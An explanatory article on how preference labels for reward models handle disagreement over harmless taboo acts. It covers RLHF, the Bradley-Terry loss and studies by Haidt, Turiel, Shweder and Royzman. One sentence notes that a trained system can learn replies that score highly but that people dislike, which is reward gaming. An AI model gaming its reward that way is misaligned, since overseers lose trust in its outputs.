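# Rater disagreement over harmless taboo acts in the preference data that trains reward models

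## What are preference labels, reward models and harmless taboo acts?

Companies that build AI chat systems train them partly on human judgments. Raters read two replies to the same question and mark the better one, which produces a preference label. A program called a reward model learns from thousands of these labels what kind of reply people like. Raters often disagree, much of the time about length or layout but sometimes about morality. One hard kind of moral disagreement is over harmless taboo acts, which break a strong norm but hurt nobody. For example, a family eats its own dog after a car has killed it, or a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. Some people think these acts are plainly wrong, while others see nothing to object to. When raters include both groups, the training data contains both verdicts, and the developer has to turn them into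 a training signal somehow.

### From two replies to a trained system

The technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard three-stage recipe to InstructGPT, a system that OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that system in detail.

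The first stage starts with a language model trained only to continue text. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, many written by hand, until it answers questions instead of continuing them.

In the second stage, raters compare replies, and each comparison produces a preference label, a record of which of two replies to the same prompt is better. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), each of Anthropic's records from that year held a prompt, two replies, and a rater's mark for the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. To collect labels faster, OpenAI showed each rater between four and nine replies at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 labels, one for each pair. OpenAI then trained a reward model on these labels. This is a language model with its last layer changed so that it takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs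 a single number, the reply's score.

In the third stage, the system writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could never read everything the system writes during training. Because it is an imperfect substitute, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the system drifted too far from where it had started. Without a limit like this, a system can learn to write replies that score highly but that people do not like.

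The raters behind InstructGPT were about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Any two of them agreed on a comparison about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a system to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their raters and researchers, and did not claim that it captured "human values" more broadly.

Training practice has changed since 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists experts, other AI systems and automatic checkers as sources of labels in addition to ordinary raters. But whether a family may eat its dog has no checkable answer. Training on such questions still requires preference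 labels or a substitute for them, and a person or company still has to decide which answer counts as better.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to the raters' choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are two replies to the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the chance that a rater picks A. The reward model gives the replies scores r(A) and r(B). exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

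The formula above comes from giving each reply a positive strength and setting the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) lets the score r be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives the formula.

The predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A scores one point higher, 88 percent at two points, and 95 percent at three.

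Training starts with arbitrary scores and corrects them against the labels. The correction uses a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts a label badly:

L = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) )

L is the loss for one label, log is the natural logarithm, and r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the scores of the reply the rater picked and the one the rater passed over. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry chance of the rater's choice. Training adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to minimize the average loss over all labels.

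Suppose the reward model scores one reply at 2 and the other at 0. If a rater preferred the first reply, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the scores only slightly. If a rater preferred the second, the loss is about 2.13 and training moves the scores closer together. When raters disagree, their labels therefore have opposite effects on the gap between the scores.

The formula gives each reply a single score, an approximation that yields a convenient loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* is explicit that this does not imply that human values lie along one line. The score reflects whatever the raters responded to in the particular replies they saw, which could be honesty, politeness, length, moral agreement or some blend of these.

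### Acts that offend and have no victim

A harmless taboo act violates a strong norm, but the person describing it presents it as private, victimless and, if others take part, consensual. The best-known examples are short stories that Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote and read to people in Brazil and the United States for their moral psychology study, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993). In one story, a car kills a family's dog in front of their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cut up the body, cook it and eat it for dinner.

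It matters that the family did not kill the dog or make it suffer. Privacy matters too, because burning a flag in a public square may distress onlookers, and someone who cares only about harm could condemn it for that reason. Haidt and colleagues drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who considered such acts harmless in a narrow sense, because they damage no interest of other people except the interest in not being offended.

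"Harmless" can be confusing here because AI developers use the word constantly in a different sense. It can mean that the act is harmless, that the reply about the act is harmless, or that the rater believes the act is harmless, and one of these can easily be true when another is false.

Applied to the act, the word reports what the story says. The dog was already dead and the story mentions no injury to anyone.

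When "harmless" describes a reply, it concerns what an AI system's words might do. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic's raters to provoke a system into bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and then to mark the more harmful of two replies. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a more detailed instruction, which has an AI judge consider whether a reply is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives weighty advice without care. None of these criteria depends on whether the act under discussion had a victim. A sober history of a famous poisoning can be a harmless reply, for example, while a reply about eating dog, which hurt nobody, could be harmful if it sneers at the countries where people do it.

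Even this second sense is hard to apply. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to guess how somebody would later use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

The third sense is perceived harm, the harm a rater believes an act does or risks, whatever the description says. A rater can read that nobody was hurt and still suspect that the meat made the family ill, as some of the adults whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed did. Even a careful rater can do this, because stories leave out details and people fill them in.

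### One question and three replies

Suppose a user tells the dog story to an AI system and asks whether the family did anything wrong. The system produces three replies.

- Reply C condemns the act. It says that a pet is a companion, and that eating it was wrong even though the dog was already dead.
- Reply P permits the act. It says that nobody suffered, the dinner was the family's own business, and nothing wrong was done.
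- Reply D describes the disagreement. It explains why some people see a betrayal or a degradation in the meal while others see only meat, and it takes no side.

A rater who ranks them C, D, P supplies three labels: C over D, C over P, and D over P. A second rater who ranks them P, D, C reverses all three. The first rater may condemn the family while the second does not, but the labels alone do not establish this.

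A rater who labels C over P may mean that the act was wrong and that C got the answer right. Or the rater may have preferred the way C was written, perhaps because P was curt with a user who seemed upset, or because C was shorter or gave its reasons in a better order. The rater may also have no strong view about the family but think that a company's product should not be seen to approve of people who eat their pets, which would make C the safer response.

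These alternatives are common in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reexamined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of replies. Raters split on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where they had only slight preferences. The team then read samples of the split cases and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per case. Length was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an unclear request was a factor in about a fifth of each. The dog question is unclear in this way. A user who asks whether the family did wrong might want a verdict or help thinking it over, and a rater's guess about that could decide between C and D.

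Disagreement over safety-based refusals was a factor in 16 percent of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 ones, so its frequency depends heavily on the dataset. In one example, which is close to the dog question, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply is that none are acceptable, and the other begins to list some. A rater who prefers the first reply might object to hitting animals, or might think only that an AI system should avoid the subject.

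The instructions that raters receive are not always specific. Bai and colleagues mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, with such freedom, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third useful for action. On the dog question, the first might choose D and the second whichever reply was kinder, though both hold the same opinion of the family. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the possible sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the raters, and adds that these interact. For example, an ambiguous story may leave raters from different groups with systematically different impressions of what happened.

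So the label C over P is weak evidence of what a rater thinks about eating the dog. Asking raters about the act separately from the replies would give better evidence. InstructGPT's raters did have a box to tick if a reply "expresses moral judgment", but a tick describes the reply, and both C and P would get one.

### Two readings of a moral disagreement

If tone and safety have been ruled out as explanations, and two raters really do differ about whether the family did wrong, their disagreement could still mean two different things. Psychologists were arguing about these two possibilities long before anyone trained a reward model.

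On one reading, the raters share their values and differ in their beliefs about harm. Both think it wrong to hurt others for no good reason. The one who condemns the family believes that somebody was hurt or put at risk, perhaps the children who loved the dog or anyone who caught a disease from the meat. This follows the approach of the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues, who hold that particular rules vary between cultures while moral questions everywhere concern harm, rights and justice. Haidt and colleagues retell one of this school's examples, in which people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar held that a widow must not eat fish. They believed that fish would stir her sexual appetite, that she would act on it, and that this would offend the spirit of her dead husband. The rule looks arbitrary to Americans because, although they also think it wrong to wrong one's husband, they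 do not believe that eating fish leads to it.

On the other reading, the raters hold different norms. They could agree on every fact about the dog, the family and the consequences and still disagree about whether the act was wrong, because one of them thinks some harmless acts are wrong. This is closer to the view of the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who described three moral codes that cultures draw on to different degrees. The code of autonomy covers harm, rights and justice, and the code of community covers duty, respect and the obligations of one's role. The code of divinity treats a person as a spiritual being who can be polluted or degraded, and it condemns degrading acts even when they injure nobody. A rater who draws on this last code could regard eating the dog as a defilement even if nobody got sick.

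If the disagreement is about harm, a rater who comes to believe that nobody was hurt should stop condemning the family, but if it is about norms, the rater should still condemn them. Researchers can therefore look for people who say that an act hurt no one and still call it wrong. A single group of raters may well include some people who object to harm and others who object to a broken norm. One person may also condemn the meal on both grounds, because they worry about disease and believe that a family should not eat its dog.

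## How far do people and cultures differ over harmless taboo acts?

In the 1970s Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began asking young children about two kinds of misbehavior, such as hitting another child and wearing pajamas to school. The children thought both were wrong, but they said hitting would still be wrong at another school, even one with no rule against it, while wearing pajamas would be fine wherever the rules allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children respond differently to the two kinds by their fourth birthday. This was evidence against the view of Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, that children so young think of wrong acts simply as acts that get punished.

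Turiel built his domain theory on these answers. Moral violations harm other people, treat them unfairly or violate their rights, and people regard them as wrong whatever the local rules are. Conventional violations break a rule that a society could have set differently, such as a dress code. Personal matters affect mainly the person who acts and are nobody else's business. As Haidt explained in his doctoral dissertation, *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* (1992), the theory predicts that anyone who sees no victim in the story of the family that ate its dog will treat the act as a conventional violation or a personal matter, however disgusting they find it.

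### Shweder's challenge and Turiel's reply

Shweder doubted that the theory held outside the West. In 1987 he and two colleagues published interviews with orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, the Indian town with the rule about widows and fish, and with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighborhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. But the Indians also considered it a serious moral violation for a son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father died, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with this. Shweder concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention, meaning a norm that can acceptably differ from place to place.

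Shweder later proposed three moral codes: autonomy, community and divinity. The code of autonomy is roughly Turiel's moral domain. Cutting up the national flag for rags violates the code of community, and eating the family dog violates the code of divinity, so under these codes both acts can be wrong without a victim. Shweder argued that the West had narrowed morality to autonomy, while many other cultures kept all three codes.

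Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Indians and the Americans had in effect judged different acts. The Hindus believed that if the son ate chicken so soon, his father's soul would not receive salvation, so to them the son was hurting his father. The rule about widows rested on a similar belief. An American who held these beliefs might well condemn the son too.

Turiel's group also objected that Shweder's American participants had treated surprisingly few rules as conventions, although other studies had repeatedly found Americans doing so. Shweder's questions may have discouraged that answer, in which case his Indian participants might also recognize more conventions than he had found.

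### Six questions after each story

Haidt, Koller and Dias designed their 1993 study to address both complaints. They kept the acts in their stories private, so there were no onlookers to upset, and asked every listener whether the act hurt anyone instead of assuming it did not.

The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poorer northeast. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of higher social class, and the same numbers of lower class. The adults were aged 19 to 26 and the children 10 to 12. The higher-class adults were all university students.

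Each adult heard five stories about harmless but offensive acts. Two were about the dog and the flag, one was about a son who promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week and then gets too busy, and two were about private sexual behavior. In three comparison stories, a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, a boy ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man eats all his food with his hands. Under Turiel's theory, the first is a moral violation and the other two are breaches of convention. The children heard only one of the sexual stories. Philadelphia's Board of Education would not allow that one in public schools, so the lower-class children there heard instead about a boy who makes himself vomit so he can eat more candy.

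After each story, the interviewer asked six questions:

- Is the act very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK?
- Why?
- Does it hurt anyone, and if so, who and how?
- Would it bother you to see someone do it?
- Should anyone stop or punish the person?
- If people in one foreign country often do this and people in another never do, are both customs OK, or is one of them bad or wrong?

The last question matters most to the dispute between Turiel and Shweder. People who say one country's custom is bad are universalizing, or judging the act wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom, while people who accept both customs are treating the matter as a social convention.

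### How the adults answered

The table shows how often adults universalized. The first column of figures averages all five harmless stories. The second uses only answers from people who said the act hurt nobody and it would bother them to see it.

| Adults | All five stories | Only acts they called harmless and offensive | Dog story | Flag story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 70% | 76% | 60% | 50% |
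| Recife, higher class | 26% | 33% | 13% | 24% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 64% | 79% | 60% | 67% |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 29% | 28% | 17% | 13% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% | 60% | 57% | 50% |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 14% | 10% | 7% | 3% |

On the dog story, 60 percent of lower-class adults in Recife judged the act universally wrong, compared with 7 percent of students in Philadelphia. The gap was even wider within Philadelphia on whether the family should be stopped or punished, which 80 percent of lower-class adults supported, compared with 10 percent of students.

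People who think an act is wrong everywhere often also want to interfere with it, but some hold only one of these views. Across adults and children, 43 percent of answers to the harmless stories expressed both views and 31 percent expressed neither. In another 14 percent, respondents thought the act was wrong everywhere but opposed interference, and in 12 percent they favored interference without thinking the act was wrong everywhere. A rater could therefore believe that eating a pet is wrong in every country but that the family should be left alone.

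If Turiel was right, these gaps should close once everyone agrees that nobody was hurt. Adults named a victim or possible victim in 38 percent of cases, but usually the victim was whoever had acted, such as a family that might catch a disease from the meat. They named somebody else in only 13 percent of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they named a victim, though with 30 people in each, the study could have missed a modest difference.

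Haidt and colleagues therefore excluded every answer in which the listener had named a victim, since that person might be condemning the harm. They also excluded people who would not have been bothered by the act, since their answers cannot show whether offense alone leads to condemnation. The gap between the classes remained in all three cities, and in Porto Alegre it grew from 35 to 51 percentage points. Before this filtering, city had no significant effect on how often adults universalized, but afterwards Philadelphians universalized less than adults in either Brazilian city.

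After the filter, only about 133 of the 180 adults had any answers left, judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical test. Still, if those adults meant what they said about harm, their disagreement cannot come from different beliefs about who was hurt. Some critics doubt that they meant it, and *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) raises the possibility that people who said nobody was "hurt" still saw harm to God or the community.

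The study contains other evidence that harm played a smaller part in some groups. The students in all three cities and the higher-class children in Philadelphia, four of the twelve groups, gave mostly permissive answers. In those groups, answers about universalizing matched answers about harm (whether the person named a victim) in 66 percent of cases and answers about being bothered in 55 percent. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56 percent for harm and 70 percent for being bothered. (The remaining group was almost evenly split.) Stronger feelings do not explain who condemned the acts, because Philadelphians were more likely than Brazilians to say they would be bothered.

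People also gave different reasons. Students in Philadelphia appealed to harm, rights or freedom in 59 percent of their explanations, but lower-class adults in Recife did so in only 15 percent of theirs. The Recife adults more often mentioned duty or respect, and about a fifth of the time they just restated the norm, as in "it's wrong to eat your dog". Few people in any group talked about purity, sin or degradation, except in response to one of the sexual stories. The results therefore support Shweder's general claim that morality can extend beyond harm more than they support his code of divinity as an explanation of the dog story.

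### Class counted for more than country

Among adults, answers differed more by social class than between Brazilian and American culture. Across all five stories, the two classes in a single city differed by 35 to 49 points, while adults of the same class in different cities differed by at most 15. Students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like people from the poor neighborhood around their own campus.

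Haidt and colleagues took this as a warning that psychology studies comparing only students will make cultures look more alike than they are. The same warning applies to recruiting raters. A company could hire students in three countries, describe its raters as international, and still have very few who think the family did wrong.

Country mattered more among the children. Higher-class children universalized 82 percent of the time in Recife, 58 percent in Porto Alegre and 25 percent in Philadelphia, so prosperous families did not raise permissive children everywhere. Lower-class children universalized 93, 86 and 72 percent of the time in the same cities. The effects of both city and class were significant with or without the filter. Children also condemned more than adults did. On the stories that both heard, children universalized 69 percent of the time and adults 39 percent, even though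 the interviewers had first taught the children that some foreign customs are fine.

Kohlberg's theory could also explain the class gap. He thought that people progress from valuing rules for their own sake to asking whether the rules protect anyone's rights or welfare, and that strict parents and undemocratic societies slow this progress. Haidt applied the theory to the harmless stories in his dissertation. People at the earlier stage would be expected to condemn the woman with the flag whether or not she hurt anyone, and people at the later stage to defend her right to clean her bathroom as she likes. This explanation would fit the results fairly well, but it treats the students' answer as more advanced, which is part of what the two sides dispute. A review of 44 studies in 27 cultures, which Haidt discusses, argued that Kohlberg's standard for advanced thinking overlooked alternatives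 such as the Hindu emphasis on the value of all life.

### How much weight can the study bear?

The famous contrast over the dog is between 18 of 30 adults in Recife and 2 of 30 students in Philadelphia. If these were random samples, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be roughly 42 to 75 percent and 2 to 21 percent. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but neither figure is precise because the groups are so small.

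The samples were not random either. In Philadelphia, interviewers approached students on a university walkway and lower-class adults outside a McDonald's, and paid them three dollars each. They paid nobody in Brazil, where the students were classmates of the interviewers. The lower-class adults in Recife came from a night school, and those in Porto Alegre were maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the homes of students who took part. These workers might have given more respectable answers than they would have given a stranger. The children are a useful check, because the researchers recruited all of them through schools and still found the class gap.

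Class also overlapped with race, schooling and religion. All the higher-class Philadelphians were white and all the lower-class ones were Black. In Recife, the higher-class group had mainly European ancestry and the lower-class group mainly African ancestry. But everyone in Porto Alegre was white and the class gap there was still large, so race cannot explain all of it. Schooling is harder to separate from class. The Philadelphia students averaged 15.6 years of education and the lower-class adults there 11.5, while the lower-class Recife adults had not gone past the eighth grade. Religion varied too. Nearly all the Brazilians interviewed were Catholic, while the lower-class Philadelphians were mostly Baptist. Haidt and colleagues replied that no two real communities differ only in class, and that they aimed to find out whether concern for harm could explain every group's judgments. That is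 fair, but it means a developer cannot tell from the study whether to look for raters with different incomes, schooling or faiths.

The question about two foreign countries is also an imperfect measure. Only half of the Recife students universalized about the girl who pushes a boy off a swing, even though the story has a victim. Some of the others may just have been reluctant to criticize foreigners. But 80 percent of lower-class children in Recife universalized about eating with one's hands, so their answers about the dog may partly reflect a habit of condemning any broken rule.

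To allow for such habits, Haidt and colleagues measured how far each person distinguished the swing story from the harmless ones. Someone who universalized about the swing but about none of the harmless acts scored 100, and someone who treated them all alike scored 0. Lower-class adults averaged about 20 and students about 35. The difference is statistically significant, but it looks much smaller than the difference in universalizing.

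The interview also may not have tested Turiel's theory at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turiel's school does not use punishment to identify moral judgments, because people punish breaches of convention too. The school does ask whether an act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it, but Haidt and colleagues did not ask this. Most later studies with Turiel's own questions have used mild schoolyard stories, so they reveal little about taboos.

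Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues, from 2016 and 2020, address the dispute more directly because they asked both whether each act harmed anyone, as Haidt had, and questions much like Turiel's. Their stories involved eating a pet that a car had killed, cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and defecating in a Buddhist temple. People often gave the answers that Turiel's school counts as moral, even about acts they called harmless. Turiel's own group had reported something similar in 1991. A substantial number of American students judged a sexual taboo wrong in every country and under any law, but typically explained this by custom or by the natural or religious order instead of harm. Turiel and his coauthors chose not to call these judgments moral, a narrower use of the word that protects their theory.

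According to the encyclopedia, the question is unsettled across cultures and more careful studies are needed. That is a sensible conclusion about whether Turiel's definition of morality holds everywhere. There is stronger evidence that some people consider an act harmless but still wrong wherever it is done, because different teams found this using different questions.

### Moral dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East

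Some people hold to a moral judgment while admitting that they can give no reason for it. Researchers named this moral dumbfounding in 2000 (cited in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*). For almost two decades, the only evidence for it was one unpublished study of 30 people, and the studies that followed used Western participants. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked for it outside the West.

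The participants were 165 Chinese students, 181 Indians, and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They read a story on a screen and rated the act from morally wrong to morally right. They then read three counterarguments to the usual reasons for condemning it, and after each one said whether they still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason. Finally, they read a statement defending the act, were asked how it could be wrong, and chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong with it, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding.

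Most participants judged four stories. Two were standard dilemmas, one about pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others and the other about stealing a drug for a dying wife. The Chinese and Indian participants also judged two taboo acts, one of them sexual. For the third sample, the researchers replaced those two with the dog story and the broken promise, which they thought were less likely to offend.

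Half of the 42 Chinese students who saw all four stories were dumbfounded at least once, as were 49 percent of the Indian participants and 39 percent of the Middle Eastern and North African participants. The other 123 Chinese students saw only a story about a laboratory assistant who eats meat from a corpse, and 38 percent of them were dumbfounded.

The answers about the dog can be roughly compared with the 1993 results. About three quarters of the 215 respondents initially rated the meal as wrong. After the counterarguments, 60 percent said it was wrong and that they had a reason, 19 percent said it was wrong but could not think of a reason, and 20 percent said nothing was wrong. The researchers had recruited these people through a university, so education evidently does not make everyone permissive about eating a dog. But calling an act wrong is a weaker judgment than universalizing. In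 1993, the Philadelphia students universalized about the harmless acts only 14 percent of the time but called them at least a little wrong 40 percent of the time.

Dumbfounding does not show that a judgment comes from a special norm about harmless acts, either. In the same sample, 23 percent of those who answered the trolley story, in which a man dies, were dumbfounded by it, slightly more than by the dog story. McHugh and colleagues attribute dumbfounding to habit. People learn to classify acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them that way, and may never rehearse the reasons. Taboo acts are likely to cause dumbfounding because people seldom discuss them, but other acts can cause it too.

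The study does not show how large any cultural difference is. It tested whether dumbfounding occurred at all, which is a low standard, and it included no Western group for direct comparison. The participants were students, graduates or people recruited through a university, and everyone outside China answered in English. Scores on a questionnaire about individualism and collectivism, the trait that cross-cultural psychologists most often use to compare societies, did little to predict who would be dumbfounded. They helped to predict how often people were dumbfounded only in the Indian sample, where they and questions about meaning in life together explained about 7 percent of the variation.

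## Do raters who condemn such acts see harm that others miss?

The claim that people condemn harmless acts without a reason rests largely on one story. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister in college, have sex once on vacation. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. In 2000 Haidt and two colleagues told this story to students at the University of Virginia, and an interviewer argued with those who objected. If students said the pair would suffer for it, the interviewer replied that no harm was done.

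The arguing changed few minds. Royzman, Kim and Leeman report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that 20 percent of the students approved at the start and 32 percent at the end. Many of the rest ended up saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt explained this by proposing that people feel a flash of revulsion, reach a verdict, and look for reasons afterwards. If so, a rater who condemns the family that ate its dog may not be responding to harm at all.

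Royzman and colleagues suspected something more ordinary, which was that the students had never believed the part about nobody getting hurt.

### Did the students believe the story?

In their first study, 24 undergraduates read about Julie and Mark and rated from 0 to 100 how believable they found four claims. They mostly accepted that the pair would keep the secret (83 on average). They doubted that the two would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or people close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four claims at 40 or less. Nobody had asked these students whether the act was wrong, so they had no earlier answer to defend, although they may have condemned it silently.

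The second study repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. They could add their own reasons or choose from a list that included emotional harm to the pair and the dangers of inbreeding. The interviewer then went through the story's precautions and finished by saying that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons students gave fell from about two to 0.3. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong.

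The interview had changed what the students were willing to say much more than what they believed, even though their answers looked like moral dumbfounding. When the researchers asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said they could not. Seventeen of them had dropped their reasons or declared themselves dumbfounded while still expecting harm. When the interviewer pointed this out, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped those reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen.

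The same doubt applies to the dumbfounding that McHugh and colleagues found in China, India and the Middle East, because they measured it in much the same way.

Expecting harm was not enough to make someone condemn the act, though. Five of the seven students who approved also thought there might be bad consequences. The seven differed from the other students mainly over the siblings' relationship, which six of them thought would be fine.

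In the third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason for condemning the act. They surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. In the first survey, 68 percent said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. Four weeks later, the students said whether they could believe that no harm would follow. They also chose between the principle that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt and the principle that it is wrong even if nobody does.

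Only 14 students both believed the story and accepted the principle that an act without harm is not wrong. Ten of them approved of what Julie and Mark did. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and a third said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The last admitted that his answers conflicted but changed none of them. He was the only dumbfounded person out of 53, or about 2 percent, which is not statistically different from zero.

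This is good evidence that people who condemn the act usually have a reason, but it doesn't show that the reason is always harm. To reach their estimate, the researchers set aside the 42 percent of students in the sample who thought that harmless acts can be wrong, because those students had a reason too. When asked why they held that view, about 71 percent of these students mentioned bad consequences for people in general. They may have seen the ban on incest as a rule that protects families and is worth keeping even when a particular couple would come to no harm. Someone who thinks this way cares about harm but would not change their mind on hearing that Julie and Mark are fine.

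Political views also predicted condemnation after the researchers accounted for beliefs about harm, and liberals were more permissive. The sample was too small to measure the size of this effect well, but the result suggests that two students who expected the same consequences for Julie and Mark could still judge them differently.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to other taboos. Nearly anyone can imagine how sex might damage a relationship between siblings, but it is much harder to say whom a woman hurts by cleaning her bathroom with an old flag. When Royzman and colleagues gave the flag story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania, 27 percent called the act morally wrong. They gave reasons, such as respect for the nation's history and for a sacred symbol, but these had little to do with injury. Royzman and colleagues recognize that less educated or more traditional groups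 might have more reasons of this kind, and that all three of their main studies used students.

### Acts that could have gone wrong

People can also accept that nobody was hurt but still object to the risk. Most of us condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that readers judge Julie and Mark the same way. Things turn out well in the story, but the pair could not have known they would.

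To test this, the researchers recruited 238 Americans online and gave them two stories. One made Julie and Mark first cousins, so that fewer readers would give the most severe rating. The other was about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who takes home flesh from a donated body and eats it. Readers rated how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences and how wrong it was. The correlation between the two ratings was .64 for the cousins and .42 for Jennifer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Further experiments, which included four new stories, found correlations between .54 and .63.

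Correlations cannot show which rating influenced the other, so the last experiment changed what participants were thinking about. Some of the 636 participants read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. The others read about three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as the cousins going to Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating on a seven-point scale from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer.

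So thinking about harm makes people condemn such acts more, but the effect is small, and readers who had seen only the irrelevant list already condemned both acts. They may have thought of the harms by themselves, leaving little for a reminder to add, or most of their condemnation may have had another source. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

There is independent evidence that people consider risk when they decide what is wrong. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) reviews experiments by the psychologist Cushman about Jenny, a student welding in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she expected to, and whether the partner got burned. When people judged how wrong her action was, they considered what she wanted and expected, but whether the partner got burned hardly affected their judgment. It did affect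 how much blame they thought she deserved.

A rater who cares only about harm can still call eating the dog wrong after learning that nobody got sick, if they think the family risked the children's health. To change that rater's mind, one would have to say that the meal was safe and that the family knew it.

### Harm that people supply afterwards

So far the evidence favors the view that people who condemn these acts expect or fear harm. But they may expect harm because they have already condemned the act. Guglielmo describes a class of theories in which an early moral judgment shapes what people then perceive, such as whether someone acted on purpose. He notes that these theories are not strictly incompatible with the usual view that perceptions lead to judgments, so each could influence the other.

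The theory of dyadic morality holds that people understand wrongdoing as having two parties, one who does wrong and one who suffers. If a story has a wrongdoer but no sufferer, readers imagine one. Gray, Schein and Ward defended the theory in 2014 with five studies in which people perceived victims in supposedly victimless acts. Royzman and colleagues describe the findings as showing that people quickly and automatically infer harm from wrongdoing.

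Psychologists often cite this work in support of the harm explanation, and it does support the claim that people who condemn these acts sincerely see a victim. But in the inference it describes, people first judge the act wrong and then conclude that it causes harm. Royzman and colleagues concede that some of their own students may have reasoned this way. They reply that a belief in harm can be sincere whatever its origin, and that it gives the person who holds it a reason to condemn the act. That seems right as an answer to Haidt, who thought such people had no reasons, but it is less helpful for determining whether they would still condemn the act if they didn't believe it was harmful.

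In *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla tested whether people presume harm that a story doesn't describe. They first had 94 British students read stories about taboo acts, including one about a person eating human meat grown from a cell culture. Even when the story described no bad consequences, the students placed the act on the harmful side of a scale from benefit to harm for other people. Students who felt angrier saw more harm, while disgust made no difference once the researchers accounted for anger.

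The next two experiments used a memory task. The researchers reasoned that a gut reaction takes little effort and a justification takes more, so keeping people's minds busy should interfere only with the justification. Half the students had to remember a seven-digit number while they read about a scientist and answered questions, and the other half only the number 1. In some versions the scientist broke the taboo on eating human flesh, and in others she did not. The students rated how wrong her action was, how much it harmed others, and how much it violated anyone's rights, which the researchers called symbolic harm.

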